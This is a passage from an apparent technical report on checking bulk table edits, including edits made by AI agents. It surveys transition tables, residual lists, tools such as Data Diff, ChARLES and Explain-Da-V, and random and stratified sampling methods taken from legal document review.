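Error A now has its own cell, so the user no longer has to compare two four-digit numbers to find it. Error D is the 1 in the cell where the Africa row and Africa column cross. Only seven of the 20 cells contain contacts, so the table is quick to read.

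Errors B and E are mixed in with the correct edits in the cell of 2,599, where they are as hard to find as in the totals. Error C is in the cell of 600 because the table covers only one field. Grouping on several fields at once gave that error its own heading.

### Errors that cancel

If the agent had also moved one contact from Americas to APAC and another from APAC to Americas, the totals would stay the same, but the transition table would have two more cells containing 1. The totals would also stay the same if a faulty script had moved 1,500 contacts in each direction.

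The Census Bureau (2023) has separate measures for the two kinds of comparison, which it uses when it asks people the same question twice to test how reliable their answers are. If c people gave an answer only the first time, b people gave it only the second time, and n people took part, then

- net difference rate = (c − b) / n
- gross difference rate = (c + b) / n

The net rate compares totals, so it is zero whenever b and c are equal. The gross rate counts everyone whose answer changed. If one contact moved into Americas and one moved out, the net rate would be 0 and the gross rate 2 in 10,000.

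Totals can hide large movements. In October 2026 the number of unemployed people in the United States fell by only 41,000, to 7.07 million, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor force status flows by sex, October 2026* (2026). In the transition table on the same page, about 3.43 million people left unemployment that month and 3.39 million entered it.

Movement in both directions can also be a sign of error. Pontius, in *Component intensities to relate difference by category with difference overall*, compares maps of a Massachusetts marsh from 2005 and 2013. The area under one type of cordgrass grew by 1,294 pixels, but this was the result of gaining 5,454 and losing 4,160. If C_ij is the number of pixels that went from category i to category j, the exchange between the two categories is

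2 × min(C_ij, C_ji)

Exchange made up 56% of all the change in the marsh. Some of it may be an error caused by misaligned images, which could explain why drainage ditches seemed to have moved south. Pontius therefore treats a large amount of exchange as a warning that the mapping has confused two categories. It would be a good warning after a bulk edit too, since few instructions ask an agent to change some records from Americas to APAC and others from APAC to Americas.

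A transition table, unlike totals, requires software to match each record with its earlier version. The Bureau of Labor Statistics can match households from month to month because about three-quarters of those in each month's survey were also in the previous month's. In January 1994, a redesign changed how the bureau identified households in the data, so it couldn't link them to December's records. An agent that deletes contacts and recreates them under new keys would cause the same problem.

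### Why a chart hides a count of one

A bar chart of the Region totals would hide both errors that are visible in the numbers. If the chart is 400 pixels tall and its axis runs to 4,000, each pixel stands for ten contacts. The last contact in Africa would get a bar a tenth of a pixel high, and the bar for APAC would grow by the same amount.

Shading the cells of a transition table can fail in the same way. Liu, Jiang and Heer (2013), in *imMens*, a paper on displaying very large datasets, warn that a simple color scale can make nearly empty cells invisible. For a cell that contains x records, they set the brightness or opacity to

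Y = α + (1 − α) × ((x − x_min) / (x_max − x_min))^γ

where x_min and x_max are the smallest and largest counts above zero. They use α = 0.15 and γ = 1/3. A cell of 1 in the table above would therefore get 0.15, faint but visible, while an empty cell would stay blank. On a plain scale from 0 to 3,999, the cell of 1 would get 0.00025.

A sorted list gives each value one row, so a count of one takes up as much room as a count of 3,999. OpenRefine, a program for cleaning data, can list every distinct value in a column and sort the list by count. The Outlier's *OpenRefine Part 3* (2024), a tutorial, uses such a list to spot a year entered as 2017 instead of 2022. With the rarest value first, the list for Region would start with "Africa: 1". Error A wouldn't stand out, because 2,001 contacts have the value APAC. To find it, the user would have to sort the pairs of old and new values, which would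 put "Europe → APAC: 1" at the top beside "Africa → Africa: 1".

Some fields have hundreds of rare but correct values, such as small towns in a City field. One way to shorten the list is to show only values that have appeared or disappeared. *Illuminating Patterns of Divergence* (Poduri and Tailor, 2025) describes SmartDiff, a commercial tool that finds these values by comparing frequency tables of the two versions. For the invented batch, though, the list would show EMEA as new and Europe and Middle East as lost. The user would have to realize that Africa should also be among the lost values.

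### One wrong number

Numeric fields usually have too many different values for a transition table, so software tends to summarize them with averages and histograms. Suppose an agent has to raise 4,000 order totals by 10%. The orders average $100 and range from $5 to $2,000. For one $100 order, the agent misplaces the decimal point and enters $1,100 instead of $110.

| Summary | With no errors | With the one error |
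|---|---|---|
| Mean new total | $110.00 | $110.25 |
| Minimum | $5.50 | $5.50 |
| Maximum | $2,200 | $2,200 |
| Largest single change, in dollars | $200 | $1,000 |
| Largest single change, in percent | 10% | 1,000% |

The mean moves by only about 25 cents, since the $990 error is spread over 4,000 orders. In a histogram, one order moves from a very tall bar to a shorter one. The minimum and maximum don't change, because $1,100 is within the range of the correct totals.

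Extremes help when a wrong value falls outside that range. In *Data Diff*, Sutton, Hobson and colleagues (2018) quote an email from one of their own projects about a column of ages sorted from highest to lowest. The column had about 2,000 people over 100 and 1,400 over 120, and the email's writer suspected that months had been mixed up with years. The average age might have seemed only slightly high.

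The largest single change works for the order because it compares each new value with the old value of the same record. Percentages work better than dollar amounts here. If the agent had raised a $100 order to $120, the $20 change would look ordinary next to a correct change of $200, but the 20% rise would top the list. The bottom of the list is also useful, because an order that the agent missed would appear there with a rise of 0%.

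### Inliers

The $1,100 order is an inlier among the new totals, like errors B and E among the contacts. In *Problems with Inliers*, a US Census Bureau paper, Winkler uses the term for wrong values in the interior of a distribution, such as a temperature in the wrong units. A reading of 30 degrees Fahrenheit is just below freezing, but in a column of Celsius readings it looks like a hot day.

Winkler writes that checking for outliers can be effective if an agency only wants to publish accurate totals, but that inliers can do serious harm once people analyze individual records. Much the same is true of a customer database, where a contact in the wrong region may get calls from the wrong sales team even if the regional totals are accurate.

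Winkler's remedy is to add information until the inlier becomes an outlier. The simplest addition is the previous year's value, which serves the same purpose in a survey as the old order total in a bulk edit. Another is to split the data into subgroups. Large companies' figures may vary less than small companies', so limits set for all companies together can be too loose for the large ones. Combining variables can also help. In one of the paper's examples, plotting each of three variables against a fourth reveals no problem, but a weighted sum of the three reveals two suspect records.

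Splitting the contacts by country would have the same result as ZeroED's comparison of country and region, exposing error B but not error E.

Jobs that merge two files are especially likely to produce inliers. In another of Winkler's examples, software links records by name and address, and when it links the wrong ones, a genuine value ends up in somebody else's record. Similarly, an agent that imports phone numbers from a spreadsheet by matching names could swap the numbers of two customers called Maria Silva. Both numbers would be real, and every total for the field would be correct. Winkler improves the links by training a model to predict one file's values from the other's, then using the predictions as extra evidence in a second round of matching. But he has to train it on the best-matched 5% of pairs, and more than a tenth of those are wrong.

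### Data Diff: describing a shift in a whole column

Sutton and colleagues designed Data Diff for data that arrives in installments, such as a new table of hospital patients every year. The new rows describe different people, so there is nothing to pair them with, and the tool compares distributions instead. It looks for a patch, a short list of executable changes that would make the new table look like another sample from the same source as the old one. (In the same year, Yilmaz, Wattanawaroon and colleagues (2018), in *DataDiff*, presented a different tool with nearly the same name.)

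The idea for Data Diff came from Sutton and colleagues' use of a primitive version on a hospital table with 100,000 records and 4,000 columns. The statistics for columns 562 to 568 didn't match those of the three previous years, and the hospital then found a subtle bug in the scripts that had prepared the data.

A patch can reorder columns, or insert, delete or replace one. It can recode a column of categories by exchanging each value for another, or multiply every number in a column by a and add b, which covers changes of unit. Given an old table D₁ and a new table D₂, Data Diff looks for the patch Π that minimizes

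distance(D₁, Π(D₂)) + penalty(Π)

The distance is a sum over the columns:

- For numbers, it is the largest value of |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|, where F(x) is the share of records with a value of x or less.
- For categories, it is Σ |p₁(v) − p₂(v)|, where p(v) is the share of records with the value v.

The penalty grows with every change in the patch. Without it, the tool would "correct" tiny differences that are due to chance.

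Data Diff first finds the change with the lowest score for every possible pairing of an old column with a new one, then pairs off the columns so that the total score is as low as possible. To set the penalty for each type of change, it repeatedly draws two random samples from the same table. Any change it finds between those samples is a false alarm, so it adjusts the penalties until each type turns up about as often as the analyst will tolerate.

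Sutton and colleagues set that rate at 5% and tested Data Diff on nine public datasets. They split each dataset at random, altered one half, and checked whether Data Diff could identify the alteration. When they recoded a single column, it reported a recode 98% of the time, but it got the complete list of old and new values right in only 31% of those cases. When they altered nothing, it raised a false alarm in 3% of runs on the median dataset.

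They also tried Data Diff on the British regulator Ofcom's yearly broadband data. Comparing 2013 with 2014, it correctly found two extra columns and two that had changed places. It also proposed multiplying two columns of packet loss by 384 and 141, though the figures had changed because broadband had improved. It garbled the codes for connection types because two codes for fiber had to become one, "FTTx", and Data Diff can only exchange values one for one. It would have the same problem with the invented batch, where three regions become EMEA, even if the agent had made no mistakes.

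The changes between 2014 and 2015 were more complicated, and the patch was less accurate. *AI Assistants* (2022) describes a later interactive version in which the analyst can correct the tool. On part of the same data, this version matched a new column called Nation with three wrong columns in turn, and the analyst had to reject each one.

Data Diff will almost certainly miss a single wrong value. Error A changes the shares of EMEA and APAC by 1 in 10,000 each, so it alters the distance by at most 0.0002. Two random samples of 10,000 contacts, with a fifth of them in APAC, would typically differ by dozens of APAC contacts, and the penalties are meant to make the tool ignore such differences. That is sensible when comparing hospital patients from two different years. But a bulk edit has the same contacts before and after, so there is no random variation and even a difference of one reflects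 a real change.

Comparing distributions can also miss large-scale damage. Suppose an agent sorted the Region column of the original database without moving the rest of each row, a common accident in spreadsheets. If the contacts had been in no particular order, about 7,000 of the 10,000 would now have the wrong region. Every region would still have as many contacts as before, so Data Diff would measure a distance of zero. A transition table would show thousands of contacts in cells that should be empty.

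## Describing changed numbers by fitted rules: ChARLES

Data Diff can describe a change to a column of numbers only with one formula for the whole column. A company that raises bonuses may use a different formula for each group of employees, so an agent that carries out the raise makes correct changes of many different sizes. ChARLES is a research tool that compares two versions of a table and looks for the groups and their formulas together. He, Meliou and Fariha described a first version in *CHARLES* (2024) and replaced part of its method in *ChARLES* (2025).

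### The bonus table

Both papers use the example of a company with nine employees. In 2016, everyone's bonus was 10% of their salary. In 2017, the company began to reward education and long service.

| Employee | Gender | Education | Years of experience, 2016 | Bonus, 2016 | Bonus, 2017 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anne | F | PhD | 2 | $23,000 | $25,150 | 9.3% |
| Bob | M | PhD | 3 | $25,000 | $27,250 | 9.0% |
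| Frank | M | PhD | 1 | $21,000 | $23,050 | 9.8% |
| Amber | F | MS | 5 | $16,000 | $17,440 | 9.0% |
| Tom | M | MS | 4 | $15,000 | $16,400 | 9.3% |
| Lucy | F | MS | 4 | $15,000 | $16,400 | 9.3% |
| Allen | M | MS | 1 | $13,000 | $13,790 | 6.1% |
| Cathy | F | BS | 2 | $11,000 | $11,000 | 0% |
| James | M | BS | 3 | $12,000 | $12,000 | 0% |

The percentages don't reveal the policy, but three rules reproduce every new bonus exactly:

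- PhD: new bonus = 1.05 × old bonus + $1,000
- MS and at least three years of experience: new bonus = 1.04 × old bonus + $800
- MS and less than three years: new bonus = 1.03 × old bonus + $400

The amounts for Cathy and James, who have only a bachelor's degree, do not change. A shorter summary, "everyone receives about 6% more", would be wrong by up to $790.

The table supports some of these rules better than others. Three different bonuses fit the PhD formula, which is decent evidence for it. The last rule applies only to Allen, and "2% plus $530" would turn $13,000 into $13,790 just as well. Software can't determine from the two tables alone which formula the company used.

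### How ChARLES finds and ranks rules

Either the groups of employees or their formulas would be easy to find if the other were known, but the software starts with neither. The 2024 version first fits one line to all the records. It then clusters the records by their distance from that line, looks for conditions that describe the clusters, and fits a new line to each group.

The 2025 version builds decision trees. Each tree splits the records on one field at a time, such as education and then experience, and fits a line to each resulting group. Each step uses the split that reduces the error most at that point, so a tree can miss a split that would help only after later splits. ChARLES therefore builds many trees from random selections of fields and treats each tree as a candidate summary. The user chooses which column to explain and can limit how many fields the conditions and formulas use.

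ChARLES then gives each summary S a score between 0 and 1:

Score(S) = α × Accuracy(S) + (1 − α) × Interpretability(S)

The user can change α, which is normally 0.5. To measure accuracy, the software applies the rules to the old values and adds up how far the results are from the real new values:

D = Σ |actual − predicted|

Accuracy is the inverse of this distance, so it rises as D falls. Interpretability has four parts:

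Interpretability(S) = β₁ × Size + β₂ × Simplicity + β₃ × Coverage + β₄ × Normality

- Size is better when the summary has fewer rules.
- Simplicity is better when conditions have fewer parts and formulas have fewer variables.
- Coverage is better when each rule applies to more records.
- Normality is better when the numbers are ones that people normally use, such as 5% instead of 2.479%.

The βs are adjustable weights. The ChARLES paper omits the formulas for the four parts and doesn't explain how accuracy is scaled. In its example, the summary with the three rules ranks first with a score of 89%.

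ChARLES explains changes only in numeric fields, so it would not help with the invented batch of 4,000 contacts, where the changed fields contain text. It also assumes that nobody has added or deleted records. ChARLES is a demonstration that He and colleagues planned to show on salary data from Montgomery County, Maryland, and they report no user study. As of May 2026, Fariha's publication list had no fuller paper on it.

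### One wrong bonus

Neither paper tests whether the rules help anyone find a wrong value. The analysis below assumes that someone entered Lucy's new bonus in the bonus table as $14,600 instead of $16,400. Each employee's residual is the actual new bonus minus the predicted one.

| Employee | Residual under the exact rules | Residual under "about 6% more" |
|---|---|---|
| Lucy | −1,800 | −1,300 |
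| James | 0 | −720 |
| Cathy | 0 | −660 |
| Allen | 0 | +10 |
| Amber | 0 | +480 |
| Tom | 0 | +500 |
| Bob | 0 | +750 |
| Anne | 0 | +770 |
| Frank | 0 | +790 |

Lucy's bonus is the only one with a residual under the exact rules. The shorter summary leaves a residual for everyone, and although Lucy's is still the largest, a reader would have to decide how large a residual must be to suggest a mistake.

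Under "about 6% more", a smaller error could go unnoticed. If someone had typed $16,040 for Lucy, her residual under that rule would be +140, closer to zero than anyone's but Allen's. Under the exact rules, it would be −360 and still the only nonzero residual.

Lucy's $14,600 is also less than her old bonus, and the company had decided that nobody's bonus should fall. A check for reduced bonuses, specified in advance, would catch this error without fitting any rules, but it would miss the $16,040.

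### How an error distorts its own rule

That comparison assumes ChARLES has the right rules. In practice, it has to fit them to data that already contain the error. Lucy's group has only three people, and the line that fits their bonuses best by least squares, the usual method, is

new bonus = 1.94 × old bonus − $13,600

This line gives Amber a residual of 0, Tom +900 and Lucy −900. Half of the error has moved to Tom, so the residuals no longer show which of the two bonuses is wrong. The accuracy score doesn't help either, because D is 1,800 for both this rule and the correct one. The normality score would presumably favor "4% plus $800" if that rule were among the candidates, but fitting a line to these three people doesn't produce it.

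The result could be worse if a tree split this group by gender, one of the fields ChARLES selects for conditions in the example. Amber and Lucy would be together, and Tom would be alone. A line can always fit two people with different old bonuses exactly, and here it is 2.84 × old bonus − $28,000. Every residual would be zero, so a typing mistake would look like a policy for women with an MS, and the only clue would be the strange formula.

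This is much less of a problem in large groups. If every other value in a group follows one line exactly, a single error of size e leaves a residual of

e × (1 − h)

where h is the record's leverage, a measure of how strongly its own value pulls the line toward itself. With n records, h averages 2/n. Lucy's leverage in the group of three is ½, which is why half of her error is missing from her residual. In a group of 1,000, a typical record with the same error would have a residual of about −1,796, and most of the others would be within a few dollars of zero. Records with unusually high or low old values have more leverage, so errors in them are harder to see.

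### Why a summary should list its residuals

In a large table, a wrong value usually has a residual that stands out. But the summary may omit the value, because the score favors a few broad rules over a separate rule for one record.

In the earlier example of 4,000 orders, an agent had to raise every total by 10% but changed one $100 order to $1,100 instead of $110. The rule "new total = 1.1 × old total" is off by $990 for that order. A second rule just for that order would remove the error from D, but it would make the summary longer and add a condition that covers only one record.

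How much this matters depends on the missing formulas. Suppose accuracy is 1 − D/T, where T is the sum of the new totals, Size is 1 divided by the number of rules, and each β is 0.25. The orders average $100, so T is about $441,000. Adding the second rule would then raise accuracy by only 0.002, while the change in Size alone would lower interpretability by 0.125. With α at 0.5, the score would fall by about 0.06. The summary with the extra rule would score higher only if the user set α above 0.98.

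A stricter measure of accuracy could reverse this result. If accuracy were 1/(1 + D), the one wrong order would reduce it from 1 to 0.001, and a rule that removed the error would be well worth adding. Even then, ChARLES could add the rule only if some condition matched only that record. If Lucy were one of hundreds of women at the company with an MS and four years of experience, no condition on gender, education and experience could single her out.

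So a summary that consists only of rules can easily omit a single stray edit. He and colleagues' interface does display an accuracy figure for each group, but one large error and thousands of tiny ones could produce the same figure. It would be better to put a list of residuals under the rules, with the largest first. For the orders, the list would have one line: "expected $110, found $1,100". (The software would have to ignore differences of less than a cent, because 10% of a price is often not a whole number of cents.)

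Adding each residual to its predicted value gives the exact new value, so the rules and residuals together lose no information. Compression software already uses this idea. *LeCo* (2023) describes a method that stores a fitted model and the prediction error for each value, so it can restore the original column exactly. The method in *Lightweight Correlation-Aware Table Compression* (2024) is even closer to ChARLES because it divides a table's rows into clusters and fits a separate line to each.

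The list would also reveal many missed edits. If payroll had forgotten Tom and left his bonus at $15,000, he would not appear in the edit list, but his residual under the exact rules would be −1,400.

Other errors would leave no residual. If Cathy's record wrongly gave her an MS, payroll would raise her bonus to $11,730, exactly as the rule for Allen requires. Error E, where the American Georgia was mistaken for the country, is the same kind of mistake. As with LSdiff, a mistake repeated across a whole group would become a rule, so the user has to read the rules as well as the residuals.

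### The shortest script that reproduces a change

If a summary must reproduce the new table exactly, it can't leave out any change. In *Towards a Theory of Data-Diff*, Wattanawaroon, Macke and Parameswaran (2018) looked for the shortest series of database commands that turns the old table into the new one. (Sutton and colleagues' Data Diff is a separate project.) Each command has a condition and a change, such as "set B to 1 where A is at most 2".

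In one of their examples, a table has six rows in which A runs from 0 to 5 and B is always 0. In the next version, B is 1 in the three rows where A is 0, 1 or 2. It is 2 where A is 3 or 4, and 3 where A is 5. One command per row would take six commands, but three are enough:

1. Set B to 1 where A is at most 2.
2. Set B to 2 where A is at least 3.
3. Set B to 3 where A is 5.

The order matters because the command for "at least 3" also changes the row where A is 5, and the last command, which exists only for that row, then corrects it. ChARLES's score would penalize a summary for such a narrow rule, but an exact script has to include it or handle the row another way.

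Unfortunately, the other way can hide an error. With Lucy's bonus entered as $14,600, a script could apply the three correct rules and then use a fourth command to set her bonus to $14,600. A reader would probably notice that. But if the conditions can use gender, three commands are enough:

- PhD: 1.05 × old bonus + $1,000
- Women with an MS: 2.84 × old bonus − $28,000
- Men with an MS: 1.305 × old bonus − $3,175

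These also reproduce all nine bonuses, including the wrong one. If every command has the same weight, the method chooses this version because it is shorter. If the conditions could use only education and experience, no script would work, because Tom and Lucy match on both but have different new bonuses. The method would have to report that no script exists.

Like ChARLES, the theory assumes that no rows have been added or deleted. Wattanawaroon and colleagues also proved that many versions of the problem are NP-hard, including those where conditions can use several fields, as they do for the bonuses. No known method solves every large case of an NP-hard problem quickly.

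### Explaining added and removed rows and columns

Explain-Da-V covers changes that the other two leave out. *Explaining Dataset Changes for Semantic Data Versioning with Explain-Da-V (Technical Report)* (Shraga and Miller, 2023) describes the system, which is designed for data scientists who receive a new version of a table without the code that produced it. In the paper's example, a colleague has added columns to a table of films and deleted one film. Explain-Da-V works out that one new column is the running time divided by 60, that another is the length of the title, and that the deleted film had no running time.

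Explain-Da-V fits formulas to numbers, uses decision trees for categories, and searches for short programs that could have produced changes in text. For deleted rows, it looks for missing values, duplicates and outliers, then tries to find a condition that the remaining deleted rows share. That could be useful after a bulk deletion, which ChARLES can't handle. But He and colleagues point out that Explain-Da-V can't produce separate linear formulas for separate groups, as the bonus table requires.

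Explain-Da-V can omit a change. It rates an explanation for a new column by its validity, the share of rows for which the explanation gives exactly the right value. In Shraga and Miller's experiments, the search could stop once an explanation reached a validity of 0.95, which in a table of 4,000 rows leaves 200 with the wrong value. If the search finds no explanation, Explain-Da-V labels the change "idiopathic", or unexplained, so the user at least knows that something is missing.

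Shraga and Miller tested Explain-Da-V on versions of five datasets, with 1,702 changes in all. Its average validity ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, while the best competing method on each dataset scored between 0.26 and 0.44. Some explanations were still poor. For a column that counted a film's genres, the right method was to count the commas in the genre list and add one, but Explain-Da-V can't combine those steps. It instead chose a decision tree based on the film's rating, which was right for 65% of the rows.

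Another explanation fit every row but had the wrong meaning. A column in a basketball table marked players with a "double-double", which requires at least ten in two statistics, such as points and assists. Explain-Da-V's rule was "more than 10 assists", which fit because every player in the table with that many assists also had more than 10 points. A list of residuals would be empty, so only someone who knew what a double-double was could notice the error.

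Of the three approaches, then, ChARLES and Explain-Da-V can omit a change, and the shortest script can't.

### Work since ChARLES

No direct successor to ChARLES seems to have appeared by late 2026, but several projects have worked on parts of the problem.

In *The Past Still Matters*, Esmailoghli and Weidlich (2025) criticize Explain-Da-V for comparing tables only in pairs and for relying on fitted models that would be too slow for very large collections. They propose a single log of changes across all versions of a table, but present only a plan for the system, without test results. *SAVeD* (2025) addresses an earlier step, identifying which tables are versions of each other.

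In *Data Profiling for Change Rules*, Sharma and Chiang (2026) look for rules that give ranges instead of exact formulas. Their software sorts a single table by one column and measures the differences between neighboring rows. One rule for blood tests is that when the red blood cell count goes up by 0 to 2, hemoglobin should go up by 0.2 to 0.9. Someone could adapt this to compare the old and new values of a record, but a range would miss any error that stayed inside it.

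Language models can also describe the code that made a change. *SODBench* (Indika and Molybog, 2025) pairs 111 pieces of spreadsheet code with plain-English summaries, and its findings suggest that models can write such summaries accurately. This could help a user understand an agent's script. But the description would be the same whether or not one cell contained an unexpected value, so it can't replace a comparison of the data.

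Exact comparison is now fast even for very large tables. *Git4Data* (Gou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets agents work on separate copies of a database, then lists every row that differs. On a 100 GB table with a million changed rows, the comparison took about 3 seconds, while an ordinary database query took more than 7 minutes. The output is a list of rows, with no rules or groups. Gou and colleagues mention having an agent review that list before merging the changes, but describe the idea as unexplored.

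## Inspecting a sample: quality checks in legal document review

Groups, counts and fitted rules cover every edit in a batch, but only the features someone chose to measure. A person inspecting a sample looks at a few whole records and none of the others, but can see details nobody thought to measure. Because lawyers in the United States use software to sort document collections too large to read, they have argued for more than a decade about what such a sample can prove.

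### Recall, precision and the elusion test

Before a civil trial, in a stage called discovery, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, cites a case in which one side collected 322,524 documents and handed over about 24,000, at a cost of $791,700. To save money, many lawyers use technology-assisted review. Reviewers mark some documents as relevant or not, a program learns from their decisions, and the reviewers then read the documents it ranks highest. They stop when few relevant documents are still turning up, leaving the rest unread.

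Lawyers judge the result by two measures:

- recall = relevant documents found / all relevant documents
- precision = relevant documents found / all documents selected

In a bulk edit, missed edits lower the recall, and edits to the wrong records, such as the Brazilian contact, lower the precision.

Recall is the harder one to measure, because nobody knows how many relevant documents are among the unread ones. The usual solution is an elusion test, in which a lawyer reads a random sample of what the search set aside. If x of the n sampled documents are relevant and the search set aside N, then

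missed documents ≈ N × x / n

The fraction x/n is the elusion rate.

### The Broiler Chicken order

In January 2018, a federal magistrate judge in Illinois set out a fuller test for an antitrust case about broiler chickens. Gilbert (2018), in *Order Regarding Search Methodology for Electronically Stored Information*, required any side that used technology-assisted review to sample three piles of documents:

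| Pile | Random sample |
|---|---|
| Marked relevant in the review | 500 |
| Read by a person and marked not relevant | 500 |
| Excluded by the software, so that nobody read them | 2,000 |

The 3,000 documents go into a single set with no sign of which pile they came from or how they were first marked. A lawyer who knows the case then reads and marks them all again. This lawyer can have worked on the original review, as long as they can't see the earlier decisions. A reader who knew that a document came from the rejects might expect it to be irrelevant and mark it that way.

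The next step is to scale each result up to the size of its pile. If the piles hold N₁, N₂ and N₃ documents and the lawyer finds x₁, x₂ and x₃ relevant ones in the samples, then

- found ≈ N₁ × x₁ / 500
- wrongly rejected ≈ N₂ × x₂ / 500
- never read ≈ N₃ × x₃ / 2,000
- recall ≈ found / (found + wrongly rejected + never read)

The other side receives the estimate, a table of all 3,000 decisions, and a copy of every relevant document first found in the sample, unless it is legally privileged. The two sides then discuss whether the review is complete. Under the order, a recall of about 70% to 80% is consistent with a good review but doesn't settle the question, because the content of the missed documents also matters. If the rejected piles still seem to hold many important documents that don't duplicate others, the review continues and the parties repeat the test as needed. If they can't agree,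 a court-appointed expert decides.

Lawyers still use this design. In July 2026, the parties to an antitrust case against several health insurers asked a Massachusetts court to approve a protocol with the same three piles and blind review. According to their *Joint Progress Report* (2026), the samples would be 400, 400 and 1,200 documents, and the target would be a recall of at least 70%.

The same sampling method works for bulk edits, but that target would be far too low. In the invented batch, 3,999 of the 10,000 contacts needed a new Region, so an agent with a recall of 70% would have missed about 1,200 of them.

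### Why one pile is not enough

Many lawyers sample only the documents that nobody read, which is cheaper. The ACEDS article *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* applies the Broiler Chicken sample sizes to an invented collection of five million documents to show how this can go wrong.

| | Marked relevant | Read and rejected | Never read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 |
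| Sampled | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Relevant ones in the sample | 450 | 200 | 40 |
| Estimated relevant ones in the pile | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 |

Someone who sampled only the last pile would assume that the reviewers made no mistakes and calculate a recall of 250,000 / 330,000, or 76%. With all three samples, recall is 225,000 / 605,000, or 37%. Most of the difference comes from the 300,000 relevant documents that the reviewers read and wrongly rejected.

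Real reviews have produced gaps nearly as large. ACEDS cites a 2024 study in which the cheaper method overstated recall by 16 to 36 percentage points in five comparisons. It also quotes a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave, in which the software reported a recall of 100% but a blind review of a random sample from the whole collection put it at 64%. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* reports that the review covered 45,004 documents and had a team of 24 people. The sample of documents the software had discarded contained nothing relevant, but the team itself had rejected the relevant documents that were missing.

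At least one court has rejected a test that excluded some documents. eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* (2025) describes a case about insulin prices in which Express Scripts wanted to leave documents that had already been through quality control out of the test. The judge thought this could make the recall figure unreliable and ordered the Broiler Chicken method with a sample from the full collection.

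An agent may miss a contact because its search doesn't return it, or because it opens the contact and wrongly decides that nothing needs to change. A user who sampled only the contacts that the agent never opened would find none of the second kind of mistake, so the sample has to come from all 6,000 unchanged contacts.

### Fifty rows from the invented batch

Suppose the user draws 50 of the 4,000 edits at random and checks each one perfectly. The chance that the sample includes a given stray edit, such as error A, is 50/4,000, or 1.25%. The chance that it includes at least one of errors A, B, C and E is

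1 − (3950 × 3949 × 3948 × 3947) / (4000 × 3999 × 3998 × 3997) ≈ 4.9%

So about 19 times in 20, all 50 rows would be correct.

A clean sample does limit how bad the batch can be. If a share p of the edits were wrong, the chance of drawing n correct rows would be about (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest error rate that is still compatible with a clean sample at 95% confidence:

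p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If 50 sampled rows contain no errors, the error rate in the batch could therefore still be as high as about 6%. With 300 clean rows, that limit falls to about 1%. The last column below gives the limit as a number of edits, adjusted for the size of the batch.

| Rows checked | Chance of including one given stray | Chance of including at least one of the four | Wrong edits still possible if every row is clean |
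|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.25% | 4.9% | About 230 |
| 300 | 7.5% | 27% | 38 |
| 1,000 | 25% | 68% | 10 |
| 3,800 | 95% | Over 99.9% | 1 |

The user has to check 3,800 rows, nearly the whole set, for a 95% chance of including a given stray. Checking about 2,100 gives a 95% chance of including at least one of the four. Lawyers have the same difficulty when relevant documents are rare. ACEDS's *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation* notes that sampling enough documents for a useful estimate of recall then becomes increasingly burdensome.

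Error D, the Kenyan contact that the agent missed, can't appear in any sample of the edits. To find it, the user has to sample the 6,000 untouched contacts. A sample of 50 has a 0.83% chance of including it, and a 95% chance requires a sample of 5,700. A sample of 2,000, the size used in Broiler Chicken, would include it one time in three. The formula would then give an estimate of three missed edits if the sample included the contact and zero if it didn't, although the true number is one.

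Software could easily copy the blind review by mixing edited and untouched contacts, hiding the Region field, and having the reviewer fill it in. This resembles typing data twice, which worked much better than checking by eye in Barchard and Pace's experiment.

### Errors that only a sample would reveal

Random sampling is much better at finding common errors, whatever form they take. Suppose error E had happened 300 times because that many contacts in the US state of Georgia had Europe as their old Region. All 300 edits would pass the four checks based on the instruction, and grouping by old and new Region would put them in the largest group. But a random sample of 50 would have a 98% chance of including at least one, and would include nearly four on average. The reviewer would need to open the whole contact to see that the city was Atlanta or Savannah, but wouldn't need to think of comparing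 phone codes with countries beforehand.

Four wrong rows in a sample of 50 give a rough estimate of 320 wrong edits in the batch, with a 95% confidence interval from about 90 to 770. Even about 90 wrong edits would be enough to justify stopping to look for the cause.

### A sample that missed 28 documents

A patent case between two companies, Deal Genius and O2COOL, had an error rate close to that of the invented batch. *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms*, written in July 2023 by the court's special master, Favro, describes how Deal Genius sampled 2,397 of the 590,706 documents its searches had set aside. Two were relevant, an elusion rate of 0.08%.

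O2COOL then asked for one more search, for documents that mentioned a fan, a word beginning with "neck" and either of two surnames. The search returned 28 documents. Deal Genius judged all of them relevant, and none had been in the sample. Favro thought this raised questions about the elusion test's reliability, and ordered Deal Genius to review the results of a broader search as well.

The order to keep looking was sensible, but the 28 documents are weak evidence against the sample. A random sample of 2,397 has a 0.4% chance of including any given document, so it would miss all 28 about 89% of the time. Two relevant documents in the sample imply roughly 490 among the 590,706, so finding 28 is no surprise. The sample gave a plausible count of the relevant documents but couldn't locate them. The search found 28 because someone at O2COOL knew which names to look for.

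### Sampling by group

The Broiler Chicken method draws a separate sample from each pile, which statisticians call stratified sampling. A user can do the same with groups of similar edits and can read every small group in full. The table divides 50 rows among the five groups in the invented batch.

| Group | Contacts | Rows checked | Errors certain to be in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe → EMEA | 2,599 | 31 | None |
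| Middle East → EMEA | 800 | 10 | None |
| Africa → EMEA | 599 | 7 | None |
| Africa → EMEA, and Email changed | 1 | 1 | C |
| Europe → APAC | 1 | 1 | A |

With a plain random sample of 50, errors A and C each had a 1.25% chance of being included. Now both are certain to be included, and the chance for B and E falls only slightly, to 1.2% each.

The user has to allow for the sizes of the groups when estimating the total. If group g contains N_g edits, and x_g of the n_g rows checked are wrong, then

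wrong edits in the batch ≈ Σ N_g × x_g / n_g

If the 48 rows from the large groups are all correct, the estimate is 1 + 1 = 2 wrong edits. Someone who ignored the groups would see two wrong rows in 50, calculate a 4% error rate, and expect 160 wrong edits.

Finer groups help as long as there aren't too many small ones. Suppose the user also grouped by country, and 30 countries had a single, correctly edited contact. To read every group of one, the user would read 33 rows, including the Brazilian contact and errors A and C. If only a dozen contacts had "Georgia" in the Country field, the user could also read that whole group, which would include error E.

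### Rows that the agent picks

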